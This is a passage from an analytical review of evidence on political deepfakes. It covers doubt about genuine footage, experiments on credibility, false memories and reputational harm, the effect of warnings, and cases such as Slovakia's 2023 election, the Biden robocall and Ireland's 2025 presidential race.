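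Ordinary checking produced better evidence than the disputed scores. The café posted its own pictures of the visit, and the café's beams and shelves matched those in a video of the interior from September 2025. The Northwestern researchers found that the date on the counter screen was in 2026. On 17 March Netanyahu appeared in another video with the American ambassador.

Chowdhury concludes that the videos could not settle the debate. Some people clearly remained unconvinced, but nobody seems to have measured how many. The phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms between 9 and 17 March, but that count would include jokes and attempts to correct the rumour, so it doesn't measure belief. Netanyahu made at least one video to answer the rumour, but there is no evidence that the rumour changed a military or political decision. This was not a liar's dividend, because Netanyahu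 was telling the truth and the doubt worked against him.

### Is doubt better evidenced than deception?

In the detection tests described earlier, people mistook fakes for real recordings at a higher rate than they mistook real recordings for fakes. But people encounter far more real recordings than fakes, so they may still doubt a real recording more often than they believe a fake.

Suppose someone watches 1,000 clips, 20 of them fake, and misses 40% of the fakes while doubting 20% of the real clips. That person accepts 8 fakes and doubts 196 real recordings. At the rates from Groh and colleagues' experiment with people who had not been told to look for fakes, the viewer accepts about 14 fakes and doubts about 59 real clips. In both cases, doubting a real clip is more common than accepting a fake, but it doesn't necessarily do more harm. Most of these doubts will have no consequences, while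 one fake order that a commander obeys could be disastrous.

There is therefore good evidence that people sincerely doubt real recordings, but much weaker evidence that liars benefit from this doubt when there is video. Neither Gabon nor the Netanyahu rumour shows that doubt about a recording's authenticity changed an outcome. The clearest change in behaviour is among human rights groups. According to Gregory, they now have experts confirm that footage from conflicts is real before anyone challenges it, because they assume that somebody will call damning evidence AI-generated. This takes time and money even if nobody ever challenges the footage.

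Fakes can also make true events easier to deny. After a deadly strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab, an official Iranian account posted a picture of a child's bloodstained backpack that AFP found was very likely AI-generated. The strike was real, but the picture gave anyone who wanted to dismiss it an apparent fake to point to.

To find out whether doubt or deception does more damage, researchers would need an experiment that measured both. They could show people either a genuine or a fake video of the same kind of incident, followed by silence, a plain denial or a claim that the video was AI-generated. When the video was genuine, the difference between the effects of the last two responses would measure how much the AI claim helps a liar beyond a plain denial. Neither Schiff and colleagues nor Grohmann and colleagues measured this for video, because Schiff and colleagues compared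 the deepfake claim with silence and Grohmann and colleagues compared it with an apology. Another group should also see independent evidence that the video is real, as voters often would. Participants would then have to make a decision with real consequences, such as how to divide a real donation, because questionnaire ratings are easy to change.

To measure the effect of these denials outside the laboratory, researchers would need a list of damaging recordings confirmed as genuine, chosen without regard to how the people in them responded. They could then count how many of those people blamed AI, how many of the denials convinced anybody, and how often a denial prevented an investigation or resignation. A matching list of fakes would show how often a fake led its target to act. Without such lists, the comparison rests on famous cases, which are unlikely to include denials that everyone ignored.

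## What experiments show about belief and attitudes

People can suspect that a clip is fake and still think worse of the person it shows. Researchers therefore measure several outcomes that news reports tend to treat as one. If a fake video shows a minister boasting about a bribe, a viewer may find the clip credible, believe that the minister took a bribe, like the minister less, or decide to vote for somebody else. Any one of these can happen without the others. For example, a viewer who thinks the clip looks fake may still end up believing that the minister is corrupt, and a loyal supporter may accept the clip as genuine and vote for the minister anyway.

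In *Beyond Credibility*, Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025) used a single experiment to measure every outcome except voting. In spring 2023 they showed 802 Austrians one of four versions of a Facebook post about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. One group saw a genuine interview about Christian values with an accurate caption. The other three groups saw a caption falsely claiming that she welcomed only Christian refugees from Ukraine, each with a different video: the same genuine clip, a cheapfake with sound cut in from other interviews, or a deepfake in which a phone app had matched her lips to an imitator's voice. Participants then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7.

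| Version of the post | Credibility of the post | Belief that she favours Christian refugees | Her integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine clip, accurate caption | 3.78 | 3.47 | 4.06 |
| Genuine clip, false caption | 3.36 | 3.87 | 3.85 |
| Cheapfake, false caption | 3.28 | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Deepfake, false caption | 2.73 | 4.01 | 3.54 |

(The paper's text gives the deepfake's credibility as 2.37, but the differences it reports between the groups imply 2.73, so two digits were probably swapped.)

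Participants rated the deepfake the least credible version, but those who saw it believed the false claim more than those who saw the accurate post, and rated von der Leyen's integrity lower. Both differences were about 0.3 standard deviations, which is fairly small. Weikmann and colleagues found no sign that credibility ratings explained the change in what participants believed.

### Whether people find the clip credible

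*Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025) is the largest test of whether deepfakes are unusually credible. In autumn 2020, the researchers showed 5,724 Americans a news feed of real political stories. Some participants' feeds also included an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator who had run for president, as a deepfake video, a sound recording or a text headline. A professional impersonator performed the scandals. The video deceived 42% of those who saw it, the recording 44% and the headline 42%, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*.

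Those percentages probably overstate how many people the fakes deceived. Nieman Lab, covering an early version of the paper with slightly different figures, reports that 47% of viewers thought the deepfake was more likely real than not, but 30% thought the same of a comedy sketch that openly showed the impersonator. Some participants must have been inattentive or guessing, so the deepfake itself accounted for closer to 17 percentage points.

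Other comparisons have had mixed results. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 papers, only six of which compared deepfakes with other kinds of misinformation. In two, people rated deepfakes as more credible and vivid than text. In the other four, deepfakes had no clear advantage in credibility or in creating false memories.

Research on ordinary political video suggests that the format itself has a small advantage over text. Tech Policy Press' *Video may be more believable than text but not necessarily more persuasive* describes two surveys of more than 7,500 people in which Wittenberg and colleagues (2021) compared videos, including political advertisements, with their transcripts. People were more likely to believe that an event had happened if they saw it on video. However, the difference in attitudes between video and text was no bigger than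 the difference between text and seeing nothing, according to a passage quoted by The Next Web (2021).

Viewers may also be growing more sceptical. The International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific consortium, pooled 60 results from 24 publications with 33,801 participants. The Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* (2026) summarises the panel's finding that scepticism about visual misinformation has increased over time, while AI-written text was rated as more credible in more recent studies. Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026), two of the panel's scientists, conclude in *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* that text is now the more immediate danger. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a trend across studies that used different fakes can't show how people would react to the best current video, and low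 credibility did not protect von der Leyen's reputation.

### Whether they hold the false belief

In the Austrian experiment, average belief in the false claim rose with the deepfake from 3.47, which is mild disbelief, to 4.01, which is almost exactly neutral. Participants did not become more likely to accept broader false claims, such as that EU rules give refugees from Christian countries special benefits.

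Belief was only 0.14 points higher with the deepfake than with a false caption on real footage. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that the deepfake misled people more. The question was close to what von der Leyen appeared to say in the fake clips, so some people may have been reporting what they had just heard rather than what they believed.

A false memory is a stronger sign of belief, because the person claims to remember an event that never happened. Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2025), in *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream*, asked a first-year student with no special training to make damaging but plausible deepfakes of two Irish politicians, Simon Harris and Mary Lou McDonald. They then showed 443 people in Ireland one invented story between two true ones. Hedrih (2025), in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters, but may not beat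 plain text*, gives the share who said they remembered the invented event:

| Format | False memories |
|---|---|
| Text only | 6% |
| Audio or video deepfake | 14% |
| Better deepfake made with a paid service | 25% |

Despite this apparently clear advantage for deepfakes, especially better ones, Murphy and colleagues conclude that their deepfakes were not consistently more effective than text. Two earlier studies had similar results. In *Deepfake false memories*, Murphy and Flynn gave 682 people fake news as text, text with a photograph or text with a deepfake, and the deepfakes did not consistently produce more false memories. Later, Murphy and others showed people deepfaked clips of film remakes that don't exist. Many "remembered" the films, but a simple written description worked just as well, according to Lero's *Deepfake videos prompt false memories of films in half of participants*.

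These memories may be shallow. When Murphy and colleagues asked the Irish participants directly which stories were false, 76% to 78% identified the invented one. A third also said a true story was false.

### Whether they think worse of the person shown

Experiments most consistently find that deepfakes damage the target's reputation, though usually only modestly. In the early version of Barari and colleagues' paper, people who had seen the deepfake rated Warren 4.5 points lower on a 0-to-100 scale than people who had seen no scandal. In the published version, the deepfake did not harm her significantly more than a real campaign attack advertisement.

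*Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) seems to contradict the finding that text works as well as video. The experiment had 2,085 participants and used fakes that implicated a fictitious politician in a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal. Both cheapfake and deepfake videos worsened people's attitudes and emotions towards the politician, but text alone did not.

The two sets of results are closer than their summaries suggest. Warren's rating was 2.9 points lower among people who saw the deepfake than among those who read the headline. Barari and colleagues reported this as no effect because the difference could have been due to chance, but it is also consistent with video doing more harm than text. If the video lowered her rating by 4.5 points, and 2.9 of those were specific to video, the headline lowered it by only about 1.6. Together, the experiments suggest that video harms a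 reputation somewhat more than text does, and that it makes little difference whether the forger used AI.

Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues surveyed over 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands three times within one week in 2021, following them for longer than most studies do (*Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors*, 2026). Some of the Americans saw a deepfake of Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the Capitol rioters, some of the Dutch saw one of Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an extreme speech against immigration, and others watched a genuine political address (Petrova, *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, 2026).

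Participants in both countries found the deepfakes much less believable than the genuine speeches, but those who saw them still thought less of the politicians. Seeing the Pelosi deepfake a second time lowered opinions of her further without making the clip more believable. Most of the effect on opinions of the politicians had faded by the end of the week. The deepfakes did not change people's political views. For example, the Pelosi video did not persuade Americans to support the riot.

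To find out whether a fake harms its victim even when viewers don't believe it, researchers have to look separately at people who knew it was fake, as Clark and Lewandowsky did in the experiments on warnings described below. Averages across all viewers can't establish this. If three-quarters of viewers dismiss a clip and the rest are completely taken in, its average credibility will be low, but the believers could account for all the damage.

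In their meta-analysis *Deepfakes’ Cognitive, Emotional, and Behavioral Impact*, Kang and Valadez (2025) analyzed 24 experiments with 20,685 participants in ten countries. They found that deepfakes heightened emotions. They also examined credibility and willingness to share, but not how people voted.

### Whether they intend to vote differently

Few experiments measure voting intentions, and their results depend heavily on the story. Hedrih reports that in the Irish study, the deepfake of Harris made with a paid service reduced people's stated willingness to vote for him by 23% and the audio version by 31%, although the paper's own abstract gives the largest reduction as 20%. The deepfakes of McDonald had no effect on voting intentions. Testing only one of these politicians could have led the researchers to conclude that homemade deepfakes are a serious threat to candidates or that they are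 harmless.

The 23% reduction was in participants' ratings of a statement that they would vote for the politician if they could. Someone can lower that rating without coming close to choosing another party, so the figure doesn't mean that 23% of voters changed sides. Dan also found that fake videos lowered voting intentions, but the politician was fictitious and had no party loyalty or record that might have limited the effect.

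### Warnings and fact-checks

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a fake can influence people who know it is fake. In the second experiment, 275 people learned about a fictional local official called John Carter. Most then watched a clip, apparently filmed secretly in a bar, in which he admitted taking a bribe. The clip was a deepfake for some and an unaltered recording of an actor for others. A comparison group watched a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession.

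Before the clip, some participants read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others read a specific warning that this video had been flagged as one. All of them then rated Carter's guilt from −3 ("definitely not") to 3 ("definitely yes"), with 0 meaning "impossible to say".

| Warning | Guilt after the deepfake | Guilt after the unaltered clip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| General | 0.73 | 1.49 |
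| Specific | 0.62 | 1.29 |

Relative to the comparison group's average of −0.29, the deepfake raised the guilt rating by 2.43 points without a warning and by 0.91 with the specific warning, which removed about 63% of the effect. Both warnings also weakened the effect of the unaltered confession. The general warning did this without making people any more likely to call the video fake, which is a good reason to avoid that warning.

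Clark and Lewandowsky then looked only at the 47 people who had read either warning, watched the deepfake and agreed that it was fake. Their average guilt rating was 0.43, still higher than the comparison group's. In the first experiment, 28 of the 52 people who accepted the specific warning still cited the video's content as a reason to think Carter guilty. The video in the third experiment showed a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. The share of viewers who believed the confession because of the video fell from 87.5% to 56% with a specific warning.

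The main weakness is that Carter is fictional, so some participants may have treated the confession as part of a story, much as a film audience accepts that a character committed a murder. Clark and Lewandowsky found no sign of this in participants' written explanations but accept that they can't rule it out. The groups were also small, with 34 to 48 people each in the second experiment.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with larger groups and a different kind of fake. In each of two experiments, 1,250 British participants read about a hit-and-run crash, and most of them also watched a deepfake of a witness who named a local politician as the driver. This time the warning said both that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was "likely to be false". It lowered people's ratings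 of the politician's guilt, but the ratings stayed well above those of people who had seen no video. Even combined with a voice-over saying that the witness had fraud convictions, the warning removed only about half of the video's effect. The experiments replicate Clark and Lewandowsky's result, but the main objection to it still applies because this scenario was fictional too.

Labels on social media may have less effect than these warnings. Spearing and colleagues showed their warning alone on the screen for at least five seconds, while a small label beside a post is easy to miss. In the panel's meta-analysis, the effects of labels on credibility varied widely with their design and context.

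The evidence on fact-checks conflicts. Dan found that a journalist's fact-check greatly reduced the damage to the politician and sometimes eliminated it. In the three-wave experiment by Hameleers and colleagues, fact-checks made people less likely to believe the footage but did not repair the politicians' reputations. The results may differ because Dan's participants knew nothing else about the politician, so they had no reason to disapprove once the scandal was debunked. The content of the corrections may also matter, because showing that a statement is wrong helps a politician less than showing that the politician never made it. Petrova describes the corrections for Pelosi and Buma as point-by-point refutations of the statements in the videos.

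Giving people information in advance has a small but fairly reliable effect in making deepfakes less credible. Valenzuela and Herasimenka found an effect of 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations for interventions such as short explanations of how AI systems produce content and make errors. Kang and Valadez found that media literacy reduced both the credibility of deepfakes and people's willingness to share them. But the literacy tips that Hameleers and colleagues tested had almost no effect. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues found that videos explaining generative AI made people call more news false without making them better at telling true from false.

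### Why the results differ

The fakes vary widely in quality. Weikmann and colleagues made their deepfake with a phone app and a voice imitator, and it was much less credible than the genuine clip. They cite two other studies in which well-made deepfakes were as credible as authentic video. Nearly all the political fakes described here predate the generators of 2025 and 2026. Better fakes would probably be more credible, but it is less certain how much more they would harm a reputation, since crude ones already do some harm.

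Results also depend on what the researchers compare the fake with. Suppose people rate a politician at 50 out of 100, a genuine speech raises the rating to 53, and a fake lowers it to 48. The measured damage is 5 points if the fake is compared with the speech, but 2 if it is compared with no video. Weikmann and colleagues used a genuine clip for comparison, as did Hameleers and colleagues, so their estimates could include some benefit from the real footage. Comparing the fake with a text version of the same lie tests whether the video adds anything.

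The content of the faked statement may matter most. In a second test by Barari and colleagues, only 21% of people recognised a deepfake of Hillary Clinton making a mild remark about her opponent's tax plan, while 89% recognised one of Donald Trump announcing his resignation. In an experiment with 1,187 people in the United States and the Netherlands, Hameleers, van der Meer and Dobber (2024, *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies*) found that plausible deepfakes of a Democratic politician were more credible than implausible ones but did less damage to the politician's standing. A forger therefore faces a trade-off, because the statements people believe are often too mild to harm anyone. Studies of mild fakes and outrageous fakes can reach opposite conclusions about the same technology.

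Viewers' prior opinion of a politician affects their belief in a fake and the damage to their support differently. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to believe the invented scandals about Warren. But in the experiment with Pelosi and Buma, the damage was greatest among the politicians' own supporters, since people who already rated them very low could hardly go lower. A sample with many of the politician's opponents can therefore show high belief but little change in support.

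### What these experiments cannot show

In all of these experiments the researchers showed people the fake, so the results measure how a clip affects those who watch it, but not how many people would watch it on their own. The experiments may therefore miss an advantage of video. David Rand, one of Wittenberg's co-authors, suggested in a statement quoted by Gizmodo that video might catch more people's attention than text as they scroll through a news feed. Barari and colleagues came closest to normal conditions by placing the scandal among real stories, but they still decided who would see it.

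Participants also usually judged the fakes without a denial from the politician, news coverage or time to look anything up. In a campaign, all of these would tend to weaken a fake's effect. In other ways the experiments may understate the harm, because a fake in a real campaign may reach people repeatedly and come from friends they trust.

Little evidence exists on how long the effects of deepfakes last. None of the 22 papers that Ching and colleagues reviewed included a longer-term follow-up. Murphy and colleagues contacted participants again after a week and found no lasting change, but they had already told everyone which story was false. Their follow-up therefore shows that the explanation worked, but not whether the effect would have worn off without it. Testing that over months would mean leaving people misinformed, which researchers can't ethically do.

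Some psychologists expect a "sleeper effect", in which people forget why they distrusted a message before they forget the message, so its influence grows. The reputations of Pelosi and Buma recovered within the week, but a week may be too short for the effect to appear. How long a deepfake's effect lasts matters much more for a fake released a month before an election than for a fake order to retreat, which needs to work for only a few minutes.

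The experiments measured answers to questions, not what people went on to do. Ching and colleagues found no study of real-life behaviour such as voting. None of the experiments described here tested soldiers, commanders or officials making decisions in their jobs. A commander who retreats on a false order may lose a position or a career, and so has strong reasons to check the order first.

These gaps make it easy to overestimate what an experimental result would mean in an election. Suppose a deepfake lowers support for a candidate by 5 percentage points among people who watch it. If one voter in ten sees it, the candidate loses 0.5 points overall. If four-fifths of the effect fades before polling day, the loss is 0.1 points, assuming everyone votes as they told the researchers they would.

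## Whether deepfakes have changed elections

Nobody has shown that a deepfake decided an election. The most cited case is Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023. A fake recording of the liberal leader Michal Šimečka spread two days before the vote, and his pro-Russian rival, Robert Fico, won. Journalists and officials documented enough of the clip's spread to estimate how persuasive it would have had to be to change the result.

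### The Slovak recording

The clip plays a fabricated conversation over still photographs of Šimečka, who led the Progressive Slovakia party, and Monika Tódová, an investigative journalist at the newspaper Denník N. Voices like theirs discuss buying votes in Roma settlements and rewarding Tódová for her help. Tódová laughed when she first heard it, according to the International Press Institute's case study *Fake Voices of Europe*. The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) reports that she took it more seriously when friends told her that their college-educated colleagues believed it. Two days before this clip appeared, another fake recording had seemed to show Šimečka planning to raise the price of beer by 70 to 100%, according to the AI Incident Database.

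Two politicians did the most to spread the vote-rigging clip. Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister who supports Russia's invasion of Ukraine, forwarded it to his Telegram channel at 12:05 on 28 September from a private account that investigators could not trace further. Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posted it on two Facebook accounts at about three o'clock. Kőváry Sólymos (2023) collected the figures for the clip's reach in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*.

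| Where people saw it | Recorded views |
|---|---|
| Harabin's Telegram channel | Over 13,000 |
| Facebook, including about 50,000 through Marček's posts | Over 100,000 |
| One viral post on Instagram | 30,000 |
| Total | About 143,000 |

The clip also spread on TikTok and YouTube and in chain emails, for which there are no figures.

Slovak law bans campaigning for the 48 hours before an election, and the clip came out during this period. The Dial reports that officials could mention it only in vague terms, and the police warned about fake recordings without saying which one they meant. Even so, Denník N called the clip a hoax at 15:58, less than four hours after Harabin's post, and Šimečka dismissed it as "colossal, blatant stupidity". The news agency AFP, which checks facts for Facebook, published its analysis at 21:51. Facebook labelled Marček's posts as false the same day but left them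 up.

Daniel Milo, who ran the Interior Ministry's unit against foreign interference, suspected Russia but could not prove a connection. On the same morning, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service had accused the United States of trying to fix the election for Šimečka's party. The Russian news report of the accusation appeared at 11:43 in Moscow, which was 10:43 in Slovakia, about 40 minutes after the creation time stored in the video file and more than an hour before Harabin shared the clip. Two published accounts give different times, and both seem to be wrong. IPI's timeline puts the report at 9:43, before the clip existed, and The Dial puts the statement two hours after Harabin's post.

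### The mistaken exit polls

The idea that the clip swung the result comes largely from the exit polls, which showed a different winner. The Slovak Spectator reported on election night that an exit poll by the agency Focus put Progressive Slovakia first with 23.5% and Fico's party, Smer, second with 21.9%. A second exit poll showed the same order. In the official count, Smer won 22.9% and Progressive Slovakia 18.0%. The Times' *Was Slovakia election the first swung by deepfakes?* (2023) raised the possibility that the fakes explained the reversal.

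The clip can't explain the gap between the exit poll and the count. Exit pollsters ask people how they have just voted, so anyone the clip had persuaded two days earlier would have reported the new choice. The gap is a polling error. Tomáš Valášek, vice-president of Progressive Slovakia, told The Times that many Smer voters had refused to talk to pollsters because they thought the pollsters were helping to rig the election. That is probably only part of the explanation, since the Focus exit poll was wrong by just one percentage point on Smer but by more than five on Progressive Slovakia.

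Polls from before the vote are a better test, because most people answered them before the clip existed. *Robert Fico's Direction-Social Democracy (Smer-SD) leads the general elections in Slovakia* (Deloy, 2023) reports that Smer came first, as those polls had forecast, but by more than expected. *Polls by Focus, Ako, NMS and Ipsos were relatively accurare* (Dohnal, 2023) summarises a newspaper analysis which found that four agencies had been fairly accurate but that all agencies had underestimated Smer. A late swing could explain this, but so could Smer voters refusing to answer polls. A swing was possible, since The Dial reports that 30% of voters were undecided a week before the clip appeared. However, Valášek said that his party's own analysis showed it doing better among undecided voters in the last days. This is evidence against the clip having had an effect, though it is weak because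 it comes from a losing party's private analysis.

### How many people would have had to switch

The official results limit how much effect the clip could have had. The election commission's record, *Zápisnica o výsledku volieb do Národnej rady Slovenskej republiky* (Štátna komisia pre voľby a kontrolu financovania politických strán, 2023), lists 681,017 votes for Smer and 533,136 for Progressive Slovakia, a gap of 147,881.

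A voter who switches from one party to the other changes the gap between them by two votes. If the clip worked by making people switch, it put Smer first only if at least 73,941 people switched because of it, just over half the gap of 147,881 votes. That is 52% of the recorded audience, even if every view came from a different Slovak voter.

The requirement is stricter, because only people who had planned to vote for Progressive Slovakia could have switched away from it. With those 73,941 votes back, the party would have had 607,077, or about 20% of the total. If the people who heard the clip resembled the electorate, the recorded audience would have included about 29,000 of the party's supporters. Even if all of them had switched because of the clip, Smer would still have won without it.

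The real audience was larger than the recorded one. Milo told The Dial that his unit had caught only a small part of it because it could not see into closed groups. Tomáš Kriššák of Gerulata Technologies, a Slovak company that tracks disinformation, told The Times that "hundreds of thousands" had heard the clip, though the article doesn't explain how he knew. The table shows how much a hidden audience would change the calculation.

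| People who heard the clip | Share of them who would have had to switch | Share of Progressive Slovakia's supporters among them |
|---|---|---|
| 143,000 (recorded views) | 52% | More than all of them |
| 500,000 | 15% | 72% |
| 1,000,000 | 7% | 36% |
| Everyone who cast a valid vote | 2.5% | 12% |

The last row doesn't depend on any estimate of reach. Even if every voter heard the clip, about one in eight of Progressive Slovakia's supporters would have had to switch to Smer because of it. The deepfakes in the experiments described earlier mostly had only modest effects on opinions.

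Private sharing could also have made the clip more persuasive. People may trust a recording forwarded by a relative more than one posted by a stranger, and the forwarded copy comes without Facebook's label. But Kriššák found the clip mainly on Telegram channels that usually backed Fico's party, Smer, so many of the uncounted listeners were probably already Smer voters. Researchers could have surveyed people in the week after the election to find out whether they had heard the recording, from whom, and whether they had believed it.

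### Mobilising voters, and the smallest coalition party

Veronika Hincová Frankovská of the fact-checking organisation Demagog SK suggested to The Times that the clip might instead have brought people to the polls who would otherwise have stayed at home. Afifi's *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* goes further, asserting in its abstract that AI-generated misinformation "played a key role in galvanising disenchanted voters". The abstract also calls the analysis "speculative and hypothetical" because so little data was available.

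The official figures also count against a decisive effect of this kind. Each extra voter changes the gap by only one vote, so the clip would have had to bring out almost 148,000 people for Smer. Turnout was about 2.7 percentage points higher than in 2020, or roughly 119,000 people. Even if turnout would have stayed at its 2020 level without the clip, and all the extra voters chose Smer, the party would still have finished first without them.

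A much smaller effect could have changed who governed. Fico's party, Smer, formed a coalition with Hlas and the Slovak National Party, and together they had 79 of the 150 seats. The Slovak National Party cleared the 5% threshold for entering parliament by only about 18,600 votes. If it had missed the threshold, Smer and Hlas would have had about 73 seats and no majority. To make this difference, the clip would have had to win the party a number of votes equal to 13% of the recorded views. That would be a very large effect for one recording, and there is no evidence of it, but it is less implausible than a change in first place.

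De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, explain Fico's victory without relying on the clip. Pro-Kremlin websites had been active in Slovakia since at least 2010. Almost four in five Slovaks regarded Russia as a traditional Slavic brother, and 69% thought that Ukrainian refugees got preferential treatment. The previous government had collapsed after months of infighting, and only 18% of people trusted the government before the election. Over half the population already believed false stories about election manipulation, so a recording about vote-rigging matched what many listeners expected.

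These facts explain why so many people were willing to vote for Fico, but they don't measure the clip's effect, because long-standing attitudes can decide most votes while a late shock decides the last few. The two papers could therefore both be right, but De Nadal and Jančárik rely on attitudes that pollsters had measured, whereas nobody has measured the effect that Afifi relies on. Headlines have made stronger claims than either paper. The Dial's subtitle, for example, states that the video "swung" the election, although the article accepts that the video's influence can't be gauged definitively.

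### The Biden robocall

In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, voters got automated phone calls in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote. State investigators estimated that voters got between 5,000 and 25,000 of these calls. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that a New Orleans street magician made the audio in 20 minutes for $1. A political consultant who had worked for Dean Phillips, one of Biden's rivals, hired the magician.

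The Federal Communications Commission responded on 8 February by ruling that existing restrictions on artificial voices in robocalls also cover AI-generated ones, according to New Space Economy's *How Do Misinformation and Disinformation Differ and How Has AI Changed Them* (2026). By the end of the year the consultant faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, though a New Hampshire jury acquitted him in 2025.

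No study seems to have measured how many people stayed at home because of the calls. But Biden won the primary by more than 50,000 votes, even though his supporters had to write in his name. Even if each of the 25,000 calls had kept one Biden voter at home, they could not have come close to costing him the primary. The case shows how cheaply someone can deliver a cloned voice directly to voters, and such calls would matter more in a race decided by a few hundred votes.

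### The fake withdrawal in Ireland

In the last days before Ireland's presidential election of 24 October 2025, a deepfake showed Catherine Connolly, the favourite, announcing that she was withdrawing. It imitated a news bulletin from RTÉ, the public broadcaster. Another candidate, Jim Gavin, had withdrawn earlier that month, which made the claim more plausible.

The video circulated on Facebook for several hours before Meta, the site's owner, removed it. Connolly publicly condemned it and confirmed that she was still running. She then won about 63% of first-preference votes, while her nearest rival, Heather Humphreys, won about 29%. To change the winner, the fake would have had to keep more than half of Connolly's voters at home. It may have lost her a few votes, but nobody appears to have measured this.

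A false announcement that a candidate has withdrawn only has to convince supporters that voting is pointless, and only until the polls close. Unlike a false scandal, it doesn't need to change anybody's opinion of the candidate. It is also unusually easy to refute, since the candidate can appear and say that the campaign is continuing.

### The 2026 US midterms

During the campaign for the US midterm elections of November 2026, candidates' campaigns and their allies released several prominent deepfakes. In November 2025 the campaign of Mike Collins, a Republican running for the Senate in Georgia, released a fake video of the Democratic senator Jon Ossoff. The fake Ossoff defended his vote on that autumn's government shutdown by saying he could never say no to Chuck Schumer, his party's leader in the Senate. In June 2026 a group called Citizens for Sanity aired an advertisement with a deepfake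 of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, singing in a dress. The advertisement did not disclose the use of AI.

Since 2019, Texas has banned publishing deepfake videos within 30 days of an election. Vikki Goodwin, the Democratic candidate for lieutenant governor, filed a police report accusing her Republican opponent, Dan Patrick, of breaking that law. Patrick denied any wrongdoing, but the advertisements came down.

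None of these cases seems to have a published estimate of how many voters saw the fake or changed their vote. Few viewers can have thought that Talarico really sang the song, so if that advertisement had any effect, it was probably as ordinary ridicule. The Ossoff video was more likely to mislead, because it used an imitation of the senator's voice to give an invented reason for a real vote. But a drop in Ossoff's support wouldn't show that the video had caused it, because the shutdown itself or the rest of Collins's advertising could have had the same effect.

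### How many election deepfakes are meant to deceive

The best-known count is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, from 2024. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every use of AI that the magazine WIRED had collected from that year's elections around the world, and found an intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. Reason quotes their estimate that, in each of those 39 cases, someone could have hired a video editor or voice actor to make similar content without AI for no more than a few hundred dollars. One video in WIRED's collection used a hired actor and no AI.

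That half covers only the cases that journalists noticed. It leaves out fakes that nobody exposed, which would all be deceptive, so the true share may be higher. But journalists may be more likely to report an alarming fake than a harmless AI-made campaign picture, which would bias the share upwards. The count also gives the same weight to a clip that ten people saw and one that ten million saw.

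Later reviews also find that much political use of AI is open, but they don't give a newer percentage. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) classifies uses of AI by whether they are obvious or hidden and whether they promote or attack somebody. It finds that influencers, political consultants and other creators make their use of AI obvious or promotional to limit legal and reputational risk. In a typical example from 2026, Spencer Pratt reposted a video that used AI to turn him into Batman while he was running for mayor of Los Angeles. *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, a review by CIVICUS, an alliance of civil society groups, also reports that much of the deepfake use in 2024 was satire, education or commentary. It adds that voters in poorer countries encounter cheapfakes far more often than deepfakes.

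Kapoor and Narayanan's count predates the video generators of 2025 and 2026, which have made realistic footage much cheaper to produce. The proportion of fakes that are deceptive could have risen or fallen since, because the same tools also make jokes and campaign advertisements easier to produce.

### Whether demand limits what better fakes can do

Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that the demand for misinformation is a bigger problem than the supply. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier had made a similar argument in 2023. Most people get their news from mainstream sources and see little misinformation, so they would hardly notice if its quality improved. The minority who look for it can already find more than they have time to watch, and don't insist on high quality.

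Some people find a fake useful even when they know it isn't real, so how realistic it looks makes no difference to them. After Hurricane Helene struck the United States in 2024, Republicans circulated an AI-generated picture of a girl holding a puppy in a flood as evidence that Biden's government had failed. Amy Kremer, a supporter of Donald Trump, shared it while acknowledging that it was not genuine.

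The essay *Don't Panic Yet* (Simon and Altay, 2025) adds evidence that votes are hard to change. It cites an analysis of 49 field experiments on American campaigning, which found that contacting voters and advertising to them had an average effect of zero on their choice of candidate in general elections. In another experiment, researchers showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. A single deepfake is therefore unlikely to change many votes.

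The comparison is imperfect because viewers know an advertisement comes from one side, while a deepfake can pose as neutral evidence. *Don't Panic Yet* accepts that people change their beliefs quickly when they trust the source, as they did on hearing that Queen Elizabeth II had died. The forger who imitated an RTÉ bulletin was trying to exploit that kind of trust. If people still trust the real broadcaster, it can quickly expose such a fake.

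De Nadal and Jančárik reply that this is often untrue. Studies showing that people see little misinformation come from a limited range of countries, and where trust in the news is as low as in Slovakia, people turn to alternative sources. Researchers also can't see what circulates in private messages. A small group of believers can have an outsized influence on politics, as the followers of the American conspiracy theory QAnon did.

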